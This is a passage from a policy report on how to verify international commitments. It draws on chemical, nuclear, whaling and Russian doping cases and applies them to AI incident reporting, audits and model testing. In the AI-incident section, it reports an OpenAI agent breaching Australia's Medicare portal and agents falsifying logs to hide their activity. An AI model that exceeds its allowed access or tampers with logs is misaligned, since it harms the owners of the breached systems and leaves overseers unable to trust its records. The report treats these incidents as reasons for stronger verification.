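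Chemical attacks provided even stronger evidence. Investigators for the OPCW and the UN found that the Syrian government had released sarin, a nerve agent, in April 2017, more than a year after inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapon. Either Syria had hidden some of its stock or it had made more. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states concluded that the use of chemical weapons was itself proof that Syria had failed to declare and destroy them all.

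By then the OPCW knew that the declaration was false, but it could not establish what was missing. That began to change after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, besides 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. In May 2026 inspectors visited several of these with the new government's help and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the finds were "a momentous discovery" (UN Geneva, 2026).

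The new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions. It said in October that 42 bombs had since been destroyed under OPCW supervision, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In early November inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

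Access to documents also changed sharply. OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, an account of the team's work under Assad, counts more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews and 160 samples, but only a little over 100 documents from the Syrian government. By November 2026, the successor government had handed over more than 100,000 pages.

Even a cooperative government cannot answer every question. Nineteen of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised since 2014 were still open in May, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the OPCW learned of them. Still, Syria's original declaration, though false, led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad's forces might otherwise have used.

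### Biological weapons: reports without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body. In 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. In most years fewer than half of the members submitted a report, and participation rose only slightly above half in the early 2020s. A small UN office collects and circulates the reports but has no mandate to check them. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme.

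A missing report is ambiguous, since a health ministry may have nobody to fill in the forms. A submitted report is not much more informative if the state risks nothing by lying, because an honest state and a cheating one can submit the same reassuring report.

Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, propose comparing states' reports under the convention with what they tell the World Health Organization and the UN Security Council's committee on non-proliferation. A designated body would then rate each country on a scale that separates deliberate violation from a lack of capacity. The comparison would expose careless mistakes and perhaps some lies that a government failed to repeat consistently. But those other reports largely come from the same governments, so they are not independent checks. Zakaria and Naik also propose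 monitoring outbreaks, unusual purchases and satellite images, which is more promising for detecting concealment by a state.

### How a false report can be caught

A false report has to agree with outside evidence as well as with itself, which can be difficult. Japanese whaling statistics are a simple example. Until 1972, whalers could not legally take sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in the same waters. Between 1960 and 1971, only 2.8% of the females the Soviet fleet caught reached the legal length. Japan reported that 98.1% of its females did, and that 88.5% of them measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres.

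The Soviet records make the falsification obvious, but a statistician could have suspected it without them, because animal lengths vary smoothly around an average and nearly nine whales in ten should not fall within the half metre just above a legal limit. After 1971, the share of Japan's reported female whales over 11.5 metres fell to 9.1%. Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute the fall to the new international observers, who made cheating much harder. However, the legal minimum also dropped to 9.2 metres in 1972, so Japanese whalers had lost their main reason to record shorter whales as 11.6 metres long.

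Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea much faster. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea submitted its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspections began the same month. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, using fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, which is too little for a bomb.

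The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from the process. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of the heavier kinds of plutonium it contains. The mixture in a sample therefore shows roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor. The waste also contains evidence of this. If North Korea's account was true, the plutonium, the waste and the reactor's declared operating record had to match.

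Separated plutonium also contains a clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If r is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is

t ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + r) years.

A ratio of 0.05 corresponds to about one year, and 0.10 to about two. Plutonium from one short campaign should give a single date, so traces with clearly different ages point to more than one campaign.

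By July 1992, analyses of North Korea's plutonium and nuclear waste contradicted its declaration in two ways. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and it did not match the waste, though it should have if both came from a single reprocessing campaign. According to an account published by the United Nations, the analyses showed that there had been several campaigns. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it had declared.

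The IAEA asked for operating records, more samples, and access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. In September its officials briefly visited one of the sites and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had another level below ground. North Korea refused to let them return and take samples, arguing that the site was military and that the IAEA had used information from another country. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested access to both sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's governing board found it in non-compliance.

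The samples showed within about three months that North Korea's declaration was false, but the IAEA could not tell from them whether the country was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. Albright, who also drew on intelligence, estimated that it might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. That range includes the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb, 8 kilograms. More waste samples might have narrowed the range, but North Korea kept inspectors from monitoring the waste tanks, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in 1998 that removing or altering the waste could destroy critical evidence. A decade after the original declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still described it as unverified.

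The declaration was nevertheless useful because it was specific. Inspectors could test the claim that North Korea had carried out one campaign in 1990 with fuel from a particular reactor. If the government had only promised that its nuclear work was peaceful, the same samples would have raised suspicion without contradicting the promise. The false statement also gave the IAEA a formal reason to ask for access to more sites, and North Korea's refusal then became a separate violation.

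### Does reporting improve behaviour?

Self-reporting may also change what governments do. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) studied the reports that states submit under the UN Convention against Torture and found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less torture. They attribute this to the domestic response, in which local organisations write "shadow reports" that dispute the official version, newspapers cover the hearings and legislators take up the recommendations. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they add that officials learn from preparing the reports and answering independent experts' questions.

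This is encouraging evidence, but governments that already intend to improve may also report more diligently, and that is hard to rule out statistically. The process also doesn't rely only on a state's own account, since experts question its representatives in public and local groups can contradict them. Former prisoners can testify about torture, but far fewer people can testify about a secret AI training run, and many of them will have signed confidentiality agreements.

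*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) offers another reason to value reports. It argues that most states intend to keep their agreements, and that violations often come from ambiguous rules, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time needed to change policy. On this view, a report that reveals a gap is a request for help, and sanctions would be the wrong response. This explanation fits a government that files no biological report because nobody at the ministry has time to write it, and it would also fit one that knows nothing about an AI incident at a company on its territory.

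Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance looks good largely because most agreements ask little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. The more an agreement requires a state to change, the more the state can gain by cheating, and the stronger enforcement needs to be. Compliance with undemanding agreements is therefore a poor guide to compliance with demanding ones. If governments reported punctually on their AI testing practices, that would be little evidence that they would honestly report training runs above a cap.

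The cases here suggest that the direction of errors can help distinguish incapacity from concealment. Poor record-keeping should omit catches of both fin whales and humpbacks. The Soviet reports added legal fin whales and removed protected humpbacks, as one would expect from deliberate falsification. A single missing number is weak evidence of concealment, but errors that keep favouring the reporting state deserve an investigation. Syria's refusal of a visa to the inspectors' lead expert also looks more like concealment than incapacity.

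### AI reports: from company to state to other states

News of an AI incident usually has to pass from a company to its own government before it can reach another government. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that this first step is the more urgent problem for the new US-China incident channel, because neither country's leading AI companies currently provide the information it would need.

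No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The government also has little capacity to find out for itself. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal AI testing centre at $15 million, while Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million. US developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

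China has a different problem, which is that officials might have the power to ask for a report but not the expertise to notice what it leaves out. The government has broad authority over its technology companies, and its internet regulator recently introduced requirements for safety testing and model tracing. But several agencies share responsibility, and some lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

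The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI in 2026, does not close the American gap. Trump said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect" and called it "morally binding", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The article, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Lee and Hedlin add that the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no requirement or deadline for reporting them to a regulator, so a company could hide an incident without breaking the accord.

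California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both requirements are legally binding, but the reports go to state authorities, and neither law requires the state to warn foreign governments. The deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its systems poorly may never have to report. The penalties are also modest. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

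Information about an AI incident can take months to reach the affected government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Australia and the United States are close allies, and nothing in this account suggests that either government was hiding anything, so the delay of about three months is a worrying sign for countries that trust each other less.

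Incidents can go unreported at several stages, and the losses compound. Suppose that companies notice 70% of serious incidents and report 70% of those to their government, which passes on 70% of what it receives. Other states will then hear about only 34% of the incidents (0.7³). A country that manages 90% at each stage will disclose 73%. If each country has 100 serious incidents, the careful one will report 73 and the careless one 34, so the careful one will look about twice as dangerous. Governments that fear this comparison have a reason not to look too closely at their own companies, even if they would never falsify a report.

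An agreement could reduce this problem by judging states on how quickly and fully they report incidents, not on how many they have. It could also require each government to submit a dated statement every month, even when it has nothing to report. If a government signs a statement that no developer on its territory knew of a serious incident in June, instead of just filing no reports, it makes a claim that someone may later be able to disprove, as the IAEA's samples disproved North Korea's account of 1990.

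Outsiders can test a state's report only if it is detailed enough and some of the evidence lies beyond the state's control. An incident report should give the time of the incident, when the company discovered it, the model involved and the systems it reached. The operator of a breached system often has its own access logs, which investigators could compare with the company's account. The company's logs also need protection, because agents built with OpenAI models have already tried to falsify logs to hide their activity. A developer could regularly send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, as it could for model weights. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the logs, but not events the developer never recorded.

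## Testing through a state-run laboratory: the Russian doping case

A laboratory test should be harder to falsify than a written report because it measures something physical. International sport relies on such tests to catch doping, the use of banned drugs or methods to improve performance. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, sets the rules and accredits laboratories, while national agencies run testing in their own countries. This system was much stronger than any that now exists for AI commitments, but Russian officials defeated it from at least 2011 to 2015. When WADA later asked for the Russian laboratory's records, someone altered those too.

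### From the athlete to the result

An official watches the athlete give a urine sample, which the athlete divides between two numbered glass bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A sample and keeps the B sample sealed in case it needs to confirm a positive result. Metal teeth lock the B bottle's cap in place. Schneier's *Defeating a Tamper-Proof Bottle* quotes the manufacturer as saying that the bottle can be opened only with a special machine that breaks the cap.

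The laboratory receives samples labelled with numbers, not names, so its analysts should not know whose urine they are testing. They screen each sample quickly, and if the screening suggests a banned substance, they run a more careful test to confirm it. Then they enter the result in WADA's international database.

The chain of custody is the record and seals showing that the sample tested is the sample collected. It protects fairly well against a dishonest athlete or courier. In Russia, however, the same government had influence over everyone in the chain. The Ministry of Sport could get what it wanted from both the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), which could match each sample number to an athlete, and the Moscow laboratory, the only one in the country accredited by WADA.

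### How positive results disappeared in Moscow

In May 2016 WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate claims by the Moscow laboratory's former director. In *The independent person report*, McLaren (2016) called the laboratory's procedure the "disappearing positive methodology". The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) sets out the steps. When screening pointed to a banned drug, a go-between gave RUSADA the bottle number, obtained the athlete's name and passed it to a deputy sports minister, who replied "save" or "quarantine". If the reply was "save", the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported the sample to WADA as negative and changed the entry in its own database to match.

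The laboratory's chemical tests worked well throughout. But even if they detected 90% of doped samples, WADA had almost no chance of learning about a positive result from an athlete the ministry had decided to protect, and better instruments would not have changed that. The ministry could also let through some positive results for athletes it did not care to protect, so a laboratory that reported some positives could still be part of the scheme.

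But the incriminating urine was still in storage, and if WADA sent a "negative" sample to a foreign laboratory, the laboratory would detect the drug. According to a legal note by WADA (2021), this is why the scheme came to include swapping urine as well as misreporting results.

### How officials exchanged samples at Sochi

Russia hosted the Winter Olympics at Sochi in February 2014. Foreign specialists worked in the Olympic laboratory, so its Russian staff could not simply enter false results. Instead, officials swapped the urine before anyone tested it. At night they passed the bottles through a hole they had drilled in the wall between the laboratory's secure area and an "operations" room next door, and the bottles came back containing clean urine that the athletes had provided earlier. McLaren found that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, took an active part. Its officers had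 worked out how to open and reclose the bottles.

From this point on, an honest analyst with perfect equipment would have reported a clean result, because the sample was clean. Russia won 33 medals before disqualifications, up from 15 at the previous Winter Games. Host countries usually win more medals, so doping can't explain the whole increase.

After the Games, the Moscow laboratory also began swapping samples. In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, McLaren (2016) described this as a regular monthly practice for elite athletes. Phillips (2016) reported in *Over 1,000 Russian athletes benefited from conspiracy to conceal doping* that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports were involved in the cover-up or benefited from it. According to the International Weightlifting Federation's *McLaren Report Part 2* (2016), McLaren spoke at the press conference of evidence on more than 500 positive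 samples.

### What exposed the scheme

Routine testing found the drugs but did not expose the cover-up. A German television documentary began to expose it in December 2014, relying on people inside Russian athletics, and WADA set up a commission in response. Also that month, WADA made an unannounced visit to the Moscow laboratory and took samples away. Within days of the commission's report in November 2015, WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant and suspended the laboratory's accreditation.

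Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, went to the American press in May 2016 after leaving for the United States. As he had helped to run the scheme, he knew how it worked, but he also had an obvious reason to put the blame on others. McLaren therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on Rodchenkov's word, and found three kinds in the bottles:

- Scratches and marks on bottles suggested that somebody had forced them open.
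- DNA can show that urine does not belong to the athlete named on the form.
- Salt can reveal a substitution. The collecting official writes down how concentrated the urine is, so replacement urine has to match. Adding salt raises its concentration, but may leave more salt than a healthy person would produce.

McLaren called this forensic evidence conclusive, but it was available only for bottles that investigators could obtain. The Investigative Committee of Russia, a federal police agency led by a presidential appointee, had sealed the laboratory's sample store, and McLaren could not get the laboratory's computer records either.

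In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database covering January 2012 to August 2015. It contained many screening results that pointed to banned drugs but had no confirmation test and no positive result in WADA's system. This matched the procedure McLaren had described and showed it on a larger scale than a few bottles could. WADA then asked Russia for the original database.

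### What happened to the database

Russia's sports minister replied in November 2017 that he could not hand over the stored samples because they were potential evidence in a criminal case. The stalemate lasted until September 2018, when WADA declared RUSADA compliant again in exchange for a promise that authentic data would arrive by 31 December. WADA gave up much of its leverage before it had the data. A team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without a copy because it could not agree on terms of access. On a second visit, from 10 to 17 January 2019, it copied 23 terabytes.

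The tribunal established what had happened on the laboratory's computers in the meantime:

| Date | Changes to the computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | The system clock went back to 2015. Somebody deleted at least 450 backups of the database, wrote zeros over empty disk space so that nobody could recover old files there, and erased the record of these commands |
| 1–9 January 2019 | Somebody deleted 19,982 files and folders |
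| 8 January 2019 | The clock went back to May 2015, and an older version replaced the current database |
| 16 January 2019 | With WADA's team still on its visit, somebody reformatted a disk on a second server and overwrote free space on another |

On 8 January 2019, the person at the keyboard tried to return the computer's clock to the present but typed the day and month in the wrong order, which set the date to 1 August.

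WADA's reviewers concluded that the data were "neither complete nor fully authentic", Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reported. Hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the official copy. Some had disappeared as early as 2016 or 2017, soon after the scheme became public, according to a WADA report quoted by TASS.

### Comparing the two copies

Two copies of a record are useful because a forger has to change both. If an entry matched in the whistleblower's copy and the official one, either it was genuine or two hostile parties had happened to make the same false change. A mismatch showed only that at least one copy was wrong. RUSADA's forensic expert made this point, arguing that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy.

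The investigators settled the matter with a third source, deleted files on the Moscow computers. Deleting a file usually removes the computer's reference to it but leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Despite all the zeros, the experts recovered pieces of these files, and they matched the whistleblower's copy. WADA had held that copy since 2017, so nobody could have altered it to fit what turned up in Moscow in 2019. When WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert how else the same messages could have ended up in both places, the expert eventually answered, "I don't have any explanation."

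The messages came from the laboratory's internal chat. In the whistleblower's copy, an employee named Kudryavtsev tells a colleague in July 2013, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the official copy, this became a long message from the colleague to Rodchenkov about making clean samples look dirty to collect "bonuses" from athletes and trainers. Somebody had rewritten three messages, added ten and removed 25. Some of the removed messages implicated Kudryavtsev in the swapping. He had earlier been a key witness against Rodchenkov.

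Investigators could also tell without any comparison that the three messages had been rewritten. The database numbered messages in the order people sent them, but two of these were out of sequence. One new text was too long for the original's space, so it was stored in two pieces, which happened nowhere else in the database. The investigators also recovered an internal log that somebody had deleted, and it still held the original wording.

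### Russia's counterclaim

The Investigative Committee of Russia said its own examination had found the data genuine. It also said the laboratory's former managers had connected to the database from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. According to the committee, Rodchenkov was the forger and had extorted money from athletes by threatening them with false positives.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport heard the case in November 2020. RUSADA conceded that a system administrator had done most of what WADA described, apart from the messages, but said it was maintenance. The tribunal rejected this explanation. The Russian side said the 450 backups were deleted to free disk space, but about 93% of the disk was empty. A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of the instability the administrator said he was repairing. The administrator was unavailable for questioning,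 reportedly because of severe pneumonia, but RUSADA produced no medical evidence.

Timing was the main difficulty with blaming Rodchenkov. Somebody altered the messages between November 2018 and January 2019, but the last recorded remote connection was on 9 June 2016, and the Investigative Committee took control of the laboratory later that month. Russia sent WADA more data in October 2019 to support its account. WADA's experts found signs that this data had been altered in the days just before delivery, and RUSADA did not rely on it at the hearing.

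The rules required WADA to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, but the arbitrators said the evidence also met the stricter Swiss standard of full proof. They did not identify who had given the orders, and WADA did not accuse RUSADA of the tampering. The arbitrators attributed it "apparently" to the Russian authorities, which is a sensible inference because those authorities controlled the building.

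The Insider's 2026 investigation *Olympic deception* alleges that one of RUSADA's forensic witnesses was an FSB colonel and the partner of RUSADA's current head. The allegation rests largely on leaked phone and travel data. The tribunal had already dismissed the witness as evasive, without knowing of these alleged ties.

RUSADA (2021) called the findings flawed and one-sided but decided not to appeal. The Sports Integrity Initiative noted in 2019 that Russia had never acknowledged state involvement. The Russian sports minister had come close to doing so in a September 2018 letter that "fully accepted" an Olympic decision based on findings of systematic manipulation.

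### What Russia and its athletes lost

WADA asked for four years of restrictions, and the tribunal imposed two, from 17 December 2020. Russia could not host world championships or fly its flag at them or at the Olympics, and its athletes had to compete as neutrals. The reduction mattered less than it appears to, because WADA had only wanted to cover one summer and one winter Games, and two years still covered both after the Tokyo Games were postponed to 2021. The tribunal made a larger concession by not requiring athletes to prove that the manipulation had not affected them, a burden it considered excessive. It also exempted the Youth Olympics, whose competitors were probably too young to have taken part in the scheme.

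Individual cases took much longer. The figures in circulation count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 athletes | Those involved in the cover-up or helped by it (McLaren, 2016) |
| 2,262 samples | Stored samples that Russia sent to WADA in April 2019 |
| 298 athletes | Cases WADA selected for investigation from the Moscow data |
| 145 athletes | Those among the 298 whose cases tampering had made impossible to pursue, by WADA's estimate in 2019 |
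| 291 athletes | Those sanctioned by April 2026, in 22 sports |

The estimate of 145 comes from TASS's *WADA* report of December 2019, and the total of 291 from The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026), when four cases were still open. The 291 may include people outside the original 298, but the total suggests that the tampering protected fewer athletes than WADA had feared. WADA credits its recovery of deleted and manipulated data, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. But most of McLaren's 1,000 athletes have no sanction from this investigation, and the tribunal thought that nobody would ever know how many had escaped.

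In athletics, the last 12 decisions came in November 2025, bringing the total since 2017 to 66 cases, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026). (WADA counts 93 for the sport, on a different basis.) One runner, Tatyana Tomashova, finished fourth at the 2012 Olympics, received a medal in 2018 after two women ahead of her lost theirs for doping, and then lost it because of evidence from the Moscow database. Those punished included 14 Olympic or world championship medallists. The evidence eventually held up, but some of their rivals waited more than a decade for their medals.

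### Disputes and reforms since

RUSADA remains on WADA's list of non-compliant bodies, now because a 2022 WADA audit found that Russian law did not match the WADA code. WADA's director general explains this in Simonenko (2026), *Гендир WADA*. A second case before the Court of Arbitration for Sport ended in a settlement in mid-2026, and Russia's sports minister hoped for reinstatement by the autumn, according to RIA Novosti's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда WADA полностью восстановит РУСАДА* (2026).

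Russia amended its law in June 2026, and WADA has accepted the change. WADA still wants to audit RUSADA in person but says the war and drone attacks on Moscow make a visit unsafe. The newspaper Sport-Express, in *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России* (2026), calls this a pretext and points out that Russia has guaranteed the inspectors' safety. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says trust in RUSADA is still very low. In the meantime, an approved third party must supervise all of RUSADA's sample collection, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency (2026).

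In July 2026, the International Olympic Committee provisionally lifted its suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee. That suspension concerned sports councils in occupied parts of Ukraine, as Global News' *Russia at the Olympics?* (2026) explains, so lifting it does not settle the doping case.

The most useful reform was a change to WADA's rules, in force since April 2018, that makes a national agency answerable for failures its government caused. RUSADA objected that it had no control over the Moscow data. Everyone accepted this, but the tribunal still held RUSADA responsible. It agreed with WADA that the system would otherwise be "toothless", because any government could interfere without penalty. The drawback is that RUSADA's honest employees, and athletes who never doped, are punished for what other officials did. An AI agreement that made states answerable for every developer on their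 territory would have a similar drawback, though the penalties would at least fall on the government itself.

Redesigning the bottles has been less successful. After Sochi, the manufacturer introduced a new design, but journalists showed that it could also be tampered with and forged. Sports Integrity Initiative reported that experts at an accredited laboratory could not tell a compromised bottle from a genuine one.

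### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

In 2023, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre that works on nuclear safeguards, published *Beating the Auditors*, Enders's comparison of anti-doping and nuclear safeguards. Enders argues that an anti-doping agency and an IAEA inspector do much the same job, since both look for misuse of facilities and combine scheduled and random tests. Enders compares Sochi with Iraq's attempt to undermine nuclear safeguards in the 1980s, looking for what the cheats had in common and which mistakes exposed them.

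Seals are a shared weakness. *ICYMI*, a commentary by the nuclear security specialist Bunn, cites a study of 120 types of seal in common use. The researchers defeated all of them without detection under the inspection procedures then in force, taking about five minutes on average once they had worked out how. Bunn advises designing a system so that if one element fails, others still stand. At Sochi, several layers failed together because the people who were supposed to guard them were working for the same side.

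The two systems differ in who handles the evidence. The IAEA fits its own seals and can analyse samples at its own laboratory in Austria or at others outside the inspected country. North Korea could refuse to let inspectors take a sample, but it could not decide what the analysts reported once they had one. Russia's ministry could decide what the Russian laboratory reported. Before 2015, a Russian collector might send a sample to a Russian laboratory, which entered the result in the database without any outsider handling the sample.

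If a government's own laboratory tests an AI model and publishes only that it passed, other governments learn about as little as WADA learned from Moscow's negative results. They would learn more if foreign testers took part and the raw results went to an outside body as they were produced, before officials could choose which to keep.

The AI equivalent of the B sample is a sealed copy of the tested weights that another laboratory could examine later. Unlike urine, the copy would not deteriorate, and a cryptographic fingerprint stored abroad would reveal a substitution much more reliably than scratches on a bottle cap. But few developers would let a copy of their best model leave the country, so it would probably stay in a vault in the host state. The fingerprint could not stop that state from refusing access to the copy or destroying it.

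## Audits of AI developers and tests of their models

In an audit, an outside party examines an organisation's records, systems and claims. An audit of an AI developer usually includes tests of a model, but it also covers the people and procedures around the model, which a laboratory test leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, and grades audits by how much the auditors have to rely on what the company tells them.

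### What auditors examine

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous cyber abilities and holds back any model that scores too high. Auditors first read the company's rules and test reports. They then check logs to see when the tests ran and on which model, and interview staff about who had the power to stop a release and whether anyone overruled them. If they have access to the model, they can repeat some of the tests. They can also compare the sources for inconsistencies. For example, if a report is dated 3 March but the logs show the tests finishing on 10 March, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

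Auditors' access to a model varies widely. Those with "black-box" access send it questions and read the answers, much as a customer would. "White-box" access gives auditors the model's weights, so they can study its internal workings and train it further.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. Developers typically run many models, and an internal one may have fewer restrictions than the product on sale. The product may also change a week after the audit if engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool. Safeguards on the public service also don't stop a thief from copying the weights from a poorly protected server.

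A clean audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a headline might suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a sample finding that auditors, given three weeks of black-box access, found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the auditors were to detect this ability if the system had it.

### Four levels of assurance

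Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors take on trust | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Secret training runs, long-running concealment |
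| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The best audits of early 2026 were at AAL-1. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read its records of how it allocated its computing power. This would catch a developer that published only its favourable results, or one whose staff routinely ignored the release rules. It would probably not catch a developer that set out to deceive the auditors, and it is hard to assume that a government already under suspicion is not trying to do so.

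At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years, may examine anything, and see internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company must pay them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high. The remaining weakness is collusion, which a state is unusually well placed to organise.

An audit would have to meet AAL-4 to withstand deliberate deception. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" and suggests it for checking US-China agreements. The audit would need logs that reveal tampering and technicians who take sample chips apart to look for alterations. Several audit teams, chosen independently and sharing no equipment or suppliers, would reach their own conclusions. The audit would also include unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers, and specialists who attack the verification system to find its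 weak points before others can exploit them.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Access is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Several million dollars a year is little next to the cost of a large training run, but a company cannot grant AAL-4 access by contract. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments will have to take part because they control national security information. One of those governments may be the one suspected of breaking its commitments.

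### Testing a published model

Testers can evaluate a model without anyone's cooperation if its developer publishes the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) routinely tests such "open-weight" models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or adjust the answers. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two public tests. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

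Independent tests can also check a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matched American models released about two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) tested the same model in April, it put the gap at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so the differing estimates more likely reflect the choice of tests than falsified results. DeepSeek picked which results to feature, whereas CAISI had committed to its tests in advance.

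CAISI turns the scores into a single measure with a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, assuming that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The lag in months is based on when American models reached a similar score.

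The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on which tests are included. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap is widening in CAISI's data but fairly steady in an independent index, and suggests the agency may have a political agenda. That suspicion is understandable, because when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary used the press release to announce that "American AI dominates". But anyone with enough chips, including the Chinese government, can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and placed it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had named as its closest equal in cyber ability.

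Politics can also delay the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the findings went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The centre has published more quickly recently. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September.

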